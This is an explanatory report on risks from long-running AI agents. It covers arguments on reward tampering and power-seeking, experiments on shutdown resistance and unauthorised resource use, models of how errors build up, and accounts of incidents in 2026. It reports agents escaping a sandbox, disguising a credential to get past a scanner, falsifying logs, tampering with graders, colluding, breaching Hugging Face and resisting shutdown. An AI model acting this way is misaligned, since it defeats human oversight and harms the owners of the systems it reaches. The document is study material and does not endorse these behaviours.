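In training, the shop's agent sees its reward rise whenever the report comes out right. This fits equally well with two hypotheses, that the reward comes from correct reports or that it comes from the number the grader writes to a certain file. The agent can test which is true by changing the number while leaving the report broken. If the reward rises, the agent has learned that it can get the maximum reward without repairing the report.

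Cohen listed the argument's assumptions in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and that it gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It also assumes that the drawbacks of the agent experimenting with its own reward are not extreme, that the agent does not rule out in advance that tampering could bring high reward, and that at least one course of action available to it would take control from people. Cohen stresses that the argument applies only to agents that meet these conditions, and makes no claim about which agents developers are likely to build.

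Once such an agent has set its reward to the maximum, it can gain more only by preventing interruptions. More energy and resources can always make an interruption slightly less likely, but never impossible, so Cohen concludes that the agent would compete with people for them. If the agent receives a constant reward and has a risk q at each step of losing it permanently, removing that risk raises the expected return by a fraction γq/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor.

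The table compares the three incentives at different discount factors. The projects in the shutdown example are 100 steps away, and the risk of interruption is 0.1% per step.

| γ | Effective horizon | Change in return from the 20-step detour | Reward functions that favour staying on | Gain from removing the risk of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | −85% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | +2% | 59% | 10% |
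| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | +23% | 73% | 100% |

An agent would gain almost nothing from preventing its own shutdown if its horizon were ten steps, but would double its return if its horizon were 1,000 steps.

### Why tests may not reveal the problem

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument from reward maximisers to long-term planning agents (LTPAs). In the interview, Cohen defines an LTPA as an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The paper's main concern is LTPAs that plan far more effectively than humans. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people or remove their control if they can withhold something it is pursuing.

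Cohen and colleagues claim that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable LTPAs. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by Cohen's research centre, explains that a tester can find out whether an agent would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity to escape. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it. If it is fake, an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until people deploy it. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning the development of sufficiently capable LTPAs until someone finds a way to show that they are safe.

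Tests are still useful, because an agent that attacks a fake target reveals a problem that developers can act on. But passing is weak evidence of safety if the agent can tell tests from real use. Cohen expects tricks to work for years on agents that don't notice them, then fail on the first agent that does, so a long record of successful tests would not be evidence about that agent. This concern depends on the agent already having a long-term goal that conflicts with its developers' aims. If training rarely produces such goals, a clean result is what developers should expect from a safe agent, and being unable to test for a rare problem is less alarming.

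### Whether trained agents have such goals

RL researchers often describe agents as maximising reward, but the score is applied from outside the model, which need not represent it at all. One agent might repair logins out of something like habit, and another because it has worked out that the grader will score the repair. Both get the same score if they take the same actions. Critics compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, another interview, discusses both the objection and the comparison with evolution.

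In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen argued that an agent that keeps considering different possible sources of reward will get more reward in a complicated world than one with fixed habits. More effective RL should therefore tend to produce agents that do this. He described the language models of the time as weak reinforcement learners whose ability came mostly from imitating human text.

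The behaviour of Hacker-Opus, the model that Anthropic deliberately trained on hackable tasks, partly supports Cohen's argument. It shows that RL on a language model can produce something like a reward-seeker, although Hacker-Opus did not look beyond the current episode.

The objection also weakens the prediction of reward tampering more than the broader argument about power, which depends on the agent having a goal that reaches far enough into the future. An agent that plans months ahead and has learned to care about working software still has a reason to want more computing time and to avoid being switched off.

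In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow asked which choices an ideally rational agent would favour if its desires were random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that leave more options open later. The last two fit Bostrom's thesis, but Gallow regards the biases as at best weak support for Bostrom's conclusion that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

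The strength of an agent's incentive to take power depends on its goal and on what happens if an attempt fails, since success is rarely certain. In the shutdown example, suppose that resisting succeeds only 10% of the time and that failure leads to a different final state with its own random reward. For an agent that cares only about the long run, the share of reward functions that favour resisting then falls from 75% to 52.5%. If failure just leaves the agent switched off, as it would have been without resisting, the share stays at 75%.

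*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes one item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On this view, rationality requires an agent to take the means only to goals it currently has, so an agent that drops a goal is no longer required to pursue it. This may be right about rationality, but it gives limited reassurance about trained agents. An agent whose plan for next month depends on keeping its current goal can predict that retraining would spoil the plan, whether or not rationality requires it to preserve that goal.

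In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, whether money or a trusted position is more useful to an agent may depend on its final goal. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents that are close to absolute power, since absolute power would serve nearly any goal. For today's agents, the details of training are therefore more informative than the thesis.

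### Shah's argument from short training

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, co-authored the POWER theorem but thinks catastrophic misalignment is unlikely. In an interview published in June 2026 by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he accepted that developers might accidentally train agents to deceive. But he said nobody is going to run RL on year-long trajectories, and put the limit at "a week or a month at most". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, gives the limit as a week in his written summary.

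By default, Shah expects such training to teach a model to take whatever opportunities would raise its score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would help only with a much longer-term goal. He concedes that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and knows of no argument that rules this out, but he does not think this is the natural expectation.

This is a good reason to doubt that RL on short tasks leads by default to an agent with plans for the distant future, but a weaker reason to doubt that RL encourages power-seeking on a smaller scale. At one action per minute, a week contains about 10,000 actions. By the assumptions of the opening example, a detour is worthwhile if the task lasts more than five times as long as the detour, so an agent could spend up to 2,000 actions acquiring access or computing power and still benefit. The same arithmetic applies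 to disabling a monitor that would otherwise interrupt the work. Even a large-scale takeover would be compatible with a one-week horizon if an agent could complete it early enough to benefit, though this would take abilities far beyond those of a careful system administrator.

The agent could also learn goals that extend beyond the episode. During training it sees nothing after an episode ends, so a goal of scoring well this week and a goal of keeping the shop's reports correct indefinitely lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn and on what it absorbed from human text, where goals rarely have a time limit.

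Short episodes can also reward planning for the distant future. If a grader scores a business plan by its likely profit over five years, the agent learns to reason about those five years even if it finishes the plan in an hour. And an agent that learns to secure resources early in week-long episodes could do the same when a user gives it a year-long goal.

None of these routes is certain to give an agent a persistent goal of its own. A model can work out a five-year plan because someone asked for one, and then stop. The Hacker-Opus results fit Shah's prediction better than they fit these replies, though they come from one model and a particular set of environments. But Shah's limit of a week or a month describes current practice, and developers have a commercial reason to train on longer tasks as agents become able to do them.

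Shah agrees with Cohen on part of the testing problem: an agent might behave well until it is powerful enough to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. Shah is more optimistic because he expects developers to encounter many of the underlying difficulties earlier and make progress on them while mistakes are still recoverable.

### Experiments on shutdown

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that three of thirteen leading models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

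In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why, using a similar set-up. The researchers told the model to solve all the problems, which a shutdown would make impossible. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

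| What the model knew | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The first figure overstates resistance because a model that tried to save its answers before shutting down also counted as non-compliant. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully with the clearer instructions, in 500 runs each. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress. Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions caused the non-compliance, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade had also tried clearer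 instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own.

The results are strong evidence that the models did not value survival as an end in itself, because the threat of replacement made no difference. They are much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which predicts that an agent will resist shutdown in order to finish its task. A commenter on the post argued that the models had followed this reasoning but gave more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers do more RL on long tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. Another participant replied that resisting shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from a general tendency, produced by RL, to keep running whatever the task.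 The experiment shows resistance for the sake of an assigned task, but provides no evidence about whether RL produces the general tendency.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the models' resistance caused no significant harm, and that most of the other models' results are better read as evidence that such resistance is not widespread. The experiment also had a problem relevant to Cohen's claim about tests. In the version with an advance warning, Gemini's reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89% of the non-compliant runs. A model that treats a shutdown as a puzzle to solve may behave differently when the shutdown is real.

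A model might also resist shutdown because it is imitating people. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from being switched off. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. Neither explanation involves planning, so a shorter planning horizon might not remove the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking, but the proxy is ambiguous because refusal could have these other causes.

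### Experiments on resources and access

More recent experiments use ordinary office and server work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of credits, and the agent could take some from another team without the required approval. In others, it could override maintenance controls or interfere with the shutdown of a machine it was using. A program checked the system's final state to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

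Agents did so in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the shortcut was allowed, making it useless for the task lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points.

That last comparison is some of the best evidence that agents take such shortcuts because they are useful, as instrumental convergence predicts. A review of the records confirmed 83 cases, and in 74 of them the agent tried the official procedure first. In a blocked version of the credits task, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits and noted that the finance department could sort it out later, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In another case, Gemini 3 Flash described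 an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and the pattern looks more like cheating on a hard task than building up power for later.

As with cheating on impossible tests, agents behaved better when they could report the obstacle. In a follow-up on the two Gemini models, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did reminding them of the policy. Models rarely showed signs of suspecting a test, with clear signs in only 11 of the 1,680 records. But one Gemini 3.1 Pro record contains the sentence "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." If a model follows the policy for that reason, a clean result would be misleading, because the model might behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

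In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking that built up over a series of tasks. They gave each of seven models ten Linux administration tasks in a row, within one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. An agent could finish each task honestly, but it could also take an extra step that might help it later, such as giving itself permanent access while setting up a login service. Some versions of the experiment included a warning that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests.

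Other models judged the records, and Azarm and colleagues used human ratings to correct for the judges' tendency to flag too much. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% per model. The judges detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted models to do it, so the low rates are not due to judges missing obvious cases, though subtler behaviour would be harder to catch. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to the assigned goal were more pronounced than power-seeking.

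Rare misbehaviour can still matter for an agent that works for a long time. If an agent oversteps its authority in 1% of tasks, and the tasks are independent, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tasks. The harm depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone notices.

These experiments test finished models, so they cannot separate the effects of RL from those of earlier training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead follows one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The researchers gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 written scenarios, on topics such as evading shutdown and self-copying, and another model judged whether each answer expressed instrumental reasoning.

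The share of such answers was 25% after training on worked examples and 38% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. It peaked at 46% early in RL, then fell to 12% by the end. RL therefore does not steadily increase this kind of reasoning, at least in this model. In a larger version, the share was 36% after the worked examples and 22% at the end of RL. The exact figures are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak.

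The result also covers only what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it does with real tools. The RL that Alparslan and colleagues studied rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. It did not reward managing a system over days, where acquiring access early could raise the score later. None of these experiments directly tested the link between planning horizon and power-seeking by training copies of the same model on short and long episodes and comparing how they behave.

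## How errors build up over a long task

A long run can fail even when the reward is sound and the agent has no use for power, because mistakes accumulate. In the simplest model, a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If a single wrong step ruins the task, the chance of success is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right then completes 37% of 100-step tasks and 5% of 300-step tasks.

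In this model, small gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. The chance of success falls to 50% after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for an agent with 99% accuracy and 693 for one with 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the better agent would score less than one percentage point higher. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can complete keeps growing exponentially.

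The formula p^n assumes every mistake is final, but agents often recover. For example, when a mistyped command returns an error, the agent can try again. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage. Success over 100 steps is then about 90% instead of 37%, the same as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

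Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If the shop's agent misreads the time zone of the sales records, the nightly report will look plausible and no error message will appear. If the agent deletes the live database, it will notice but may be unable to undo the damage. The steps are also not independent, since one wrong diagnosis can lead to fifty wrong repairs. For both reasons, an agent's accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to its success on long tasks.

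### The half-life model and its rivals

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided counting steps by using the time a task takes a human. He assumed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of that time, however much of the task it has already done. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. Success then declines with task length in the same way as radioactive decay:

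S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to succeed on both days.

Rearranging the formula shows that the longest task an agent can complete at a required success rate s is h × log₂(1/s). For an agent with a half-life of 40 hours, about a work week, this is 13 hours at 80% success and 35 minutes at 99%. These figures are the model's predictions, not measurements.

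Ord drew this curve through METR's 2025 data for six agents. It appeared to fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not test the fit formally. Under his model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon (15 minutes against 59).

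The constant-hazard model fit human results poorly. People succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would mean success on less than 1% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that pooling results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

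In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for agents too. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and with k below 1 the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimated k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout the task, but k had hardly changed.

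*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating an attempt like a chess match between the agent and the task, each with a rating. If a task's strength as an opponent is proportional to the time t it takes a human, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t), which is a special case of METR's logistic curve. In this explanation, a long task is hard because it is a strong opponent, not because it has more steps at which the agent could make a mistake.

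The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 25% |
| Bradley–Terry | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 33% |
| METR's logistic curve, with β = 0.8 | 7 hours | 8 minutes | 36% |
| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 35% |

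The predictions are within about a factor of two of each other at 80% success, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord reports that, when fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the fit. He concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A company that needs 99% reliability before leaving an agent unattended cannot work out a suitable task length from the 50% horizon.

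Even a horizon curve that fits the data perfectly would not show that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 160 hours on the other half, and its risk of failure is constant within each task. Averaged over the tasks it has not yet failed, its chance of getting through the first ten hours is 73%, the next ten 80%, and the ten after that 86%, because failures remove the harder tasks sooner and leave a larger share of easier ones. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no Weibull or logistic horizon curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

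### Why steps go worse in longer tasks

These curves don't show why agents fail. Agents may fail more on longer tasks because they have more chances to make the same mistakes, or because length makes each step harder. Zhao tested this by giving two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and checking only the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered average accuracy on the shared steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read in the longer version. The tasks were artificial, but the result shows that some of the loss in accuracy occurs before any error has had time to spread.

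A model that has made mistakes is more likely to make others. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from poor planning by giving models the plan and all the facts they needed. The models only had to look up numbers for given words and keep a running total over many turns. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. The researchers call this self-conditioning.

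A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue text the way it began, and text that already contains many errors is likely to contain more. If one error raised the chance of another from 1% to 5% per step, the first error would take 100 steps on average and the next only 20 more. This would not change the chance of a run with no errors, but it would make recovery harder, because the agent would be more likely to make another mistake while repairing the first.

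Models that reasoned before answering were less prone to self-conditioning, but larger models were not. Current agents reason before they act, so this probably affects them less than the 2025 results for models without reasoning suggest. An agent's reasoning can still rest on an earlier mistake. If the shop's agent wrongly writes "the database is fine" in its notes on the first day, it may spend the second day looking for the problem everywhere else.

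Long runs also lead agents to lose track of instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports this problem in the company's models and describes an internal trial of one built to work alone for very long periods. Training for better recall of instructions on long runs produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts", although OpenAI gave no rates from before or after the training.

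An agent can lose an instruction when the earlier record is summarized. If each summary keeps a given instruction with 98% probability, the instruction has a 55% chance of surviving 30 summaries. The agent is unlikely to recover a lost instruction, because nothing in the shortened record shows that anything is missing. The loss then affects every later action to which the instruction applied. Better accuracy at individual steps would not help, because an agent that has lost a prohibition can still carry out the forbidden work without error.

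### Whether long runs fail by accident

An agent that breaks a rule because it forgot the rule calls for a different remedy from one that breaks it in pursuit of a wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tries to tell such failures apart by running a model many times on the same problem. It splits the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that repeats across runs, and variance is the part that comes from scatter between runs. Suppose the correct memory limit is 100. If an agent always chooses 120, its average squared error is 400, all from bias. If it chooses 80 half the time and 120 the other half, the error is still 400, but all from variance. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so incoherence is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

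Incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting, even when the researchers controlled for task difficulty. In an artificial environment, variance also became the main source of error as models grew larger. The paper compares failures caused mainly by variance to industrial accidents, and those caused mainly by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. If the trend continued, very long runs would fail mostly by accident. Developers could then reduce harm by running several agents and comparing their results, at least when no action is irreversible.

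The measure supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears to, because incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 while variance stays at 1, incoherence rises from 10% to 50% even though total error drops from 10 to 2. The model is as erratic as before but makes far fewer systematic mistakes.

Scattered results can also come from a steady goal. An agent whose goal is to pass the tests may edit a test in one run, copy a leaked answer in another and find no way to cheat in a third. If it cheats in half its runs, the measure records variance even though the goal is the same in every run. To tell whether a steady goal caused the scatter, evaluators need to look at why the agent acted as it did, as well as how much its results varied.

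A share of average error also doesn't reflect how severe each failure is. A model could fail by accident in 99 runs and deliberately disable a monitor in one, and that one failure would matter most. Power is of little use in answering test questions with a single right answer, so these questions are a poor test of whether a model seeks it. The result is good evidence that long reasoning adds accidents, but much weaker evidence that it makes dangerous goals less likely.

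### Benchmarks and delegated work

Real work adds causes of failure that benchmarks tend to leave out. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents complete research tasks from its own staff without human intervention. The estimated rates at least doubled between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

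| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far below what METR's time horizons would suggest. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete between 86% and 95% of three-hour tasks, depending on which of the four curves applies. Success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer than a constant hazard predicts. If success is 46% at three hours, it should be about 21% at six, but OpenAI found 35% for the longer group. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, and success between August and mid-October did range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

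The two sets of figures measure human time differently. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers on some repairs. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the code, a three-hour task might correspond to 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. The half-life model would then predict 39% to 77% success, a range that includes the observed 46%. This could explain much of the gap, but the calculation depends on whose working time OpenAI estimated and on a ratio METR measured on only a few repairs.

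METR's tasks also differ from the ones researchers delegate. METR selects tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, mostly ones that a person has completed. A researcher may delegate a task that turns out to be impossible, describe a task badly, or change the request halfway through. An intervention counts against the agent even if the agent would have finished the task alone.

The grading also adds uncertainty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that, for an earlier set of figures, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed at most of those tasks, the published success rates were too high. The same September report found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

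Researchers' choices about what to delegate make the trend hard to interpret. If an agent completed 80% of routine tasks and 20% of novel ones, and routine work grew from 5% to 43% of what people gave it, its overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. People may also give a better agent harder work, which hides part of its progress. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise, and OpenAI cautioned that the figures do not isolate changes in ability.

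Naam goes further with the same data, calculating that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI when both require 80% success. He attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones.

Using an 80% success threshold enlarges this gap. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing permission. For an agent with a half-life of 40 hours, the 80% horizon then shrinks from 13 hours to 3.5, while the 50% horizon shrinks only from 40 to 31. If more than 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, the agent could not reach 80% success at any task length. A ratio of 33 therefore does not mean that agents can handle only a thirty-third of the work implied by METR's figures.

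Naam's general point still has support. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models less successful on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, though people disagree about how to interpret this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, though that standard may require more than completing the task.

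### Measuring consistency

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can be relied on for any particular task. One agent might always complete half the tasks and never the other half, while another might have a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, but if they have to complete each task four times in a row, the first agent still succeeds on half the tasks and the second on only about 6%.

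METR's agents are closer to the first type. Zhao cites an analysis in which all attempts by the same agent at the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than one would expect from the average success rate. Failures on long runs are also not entirely accidental, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again, even if it goes wrong differently each time.

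Another study that Zhao cites calculated the length of task at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four attempts. This horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual one, so an agent with a usual horizon of 40 hours would have a four-attempt horizon of about 17 hours.

These repeated runs can also test the half-life model in a way that a single curve cannot. If every task has a constant hazard, succeeding four times at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the four-run horizon should be a quarter as long as the single-run horizon. The observed gap is smaller, which implies a k of about 1.6, meaning that risk rises during a task, whereas the Weibull fit to single runs gave a k of 0.6. But this calculation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao found in experiments that they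 can be harder.

Recording when an agent fails would avoid that assumption. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and records when each one first makes a claim that ends the episode. It then averages the step at which this happens, counting runs where it never happens as 20. If half of one model's runs end at step 2, half of another's end at step 19, and all the other runs last the full 20 steps, both models have the same final success rate, but their averages are 11 and 19.5 steps. A supervisor would need to watch the first model from the start, and a short trial would miss the second model's failures.

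## What long-running agents did in the incidents of 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers built to provoke or measure failures. In 2026, agents also did things nobody had planned for, sometimes to other people's computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three such cases in some detail. In the largest, agents broke into another company's systems.

### The OpenAI model that kept trying

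Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. This was the long-running model that OpenAI later trained to remember instructions better. Staff were using it on a limited scale, under monitoring, and in July OpenAI described what had gone wrong.

One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a better way to adjust the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The agent followed the contest's instructions. It was working in a sandbox, a computing environment that blocks outside access, and it spent an hour finding a way out. Earlier models had given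 up at this point.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

In another task, the agent noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to get them from the grading system. An automated scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access credential. The agent then disguised the credential and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

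OpenAI says it caught these problems because it had limited and monitored use of the model. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole runs. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks.

In the GitHub case, the agent had two conflicting instructions, and a person might also have followed the wrong one. But when the agent found its way to GitHub blocked, it treated the block as another technical problem to solve, while a person would probably have concluded that the employer didn't want the results there.

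### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. The other was an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. (The model in the first case was also internal and persistent, but this is not enough to conclude that they were the same model.)

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Each agent was told that any other method would count as a failure. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another.

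*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reconstructed what happened next. On the evening of 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service meant for installing software, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

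The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden string for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a second check, which OpenAI was not actually running, would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the string in the wrong way.

The agents therefore spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions and tamper with the scorer. They set up mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and, later, signatures to prevent impersonation. One agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified the record of a command or its output, though only in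 small trials.

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working login credentials that had leaked online. The next day agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

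OpenAI had already missed several warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents working on ExploitGym, but the on-call staff decided that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared service, staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed two days later. The incident responders had not realized that the agents were communicating.

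On 16 July, Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another internal alert. By then, agents had also broken into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

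OpenAI shut down the evaluation, stopped all training and use of the research model, and expanded its monitoring. Axios also reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model, that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assigned work. The evidence about impossible tasks is the clearest. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

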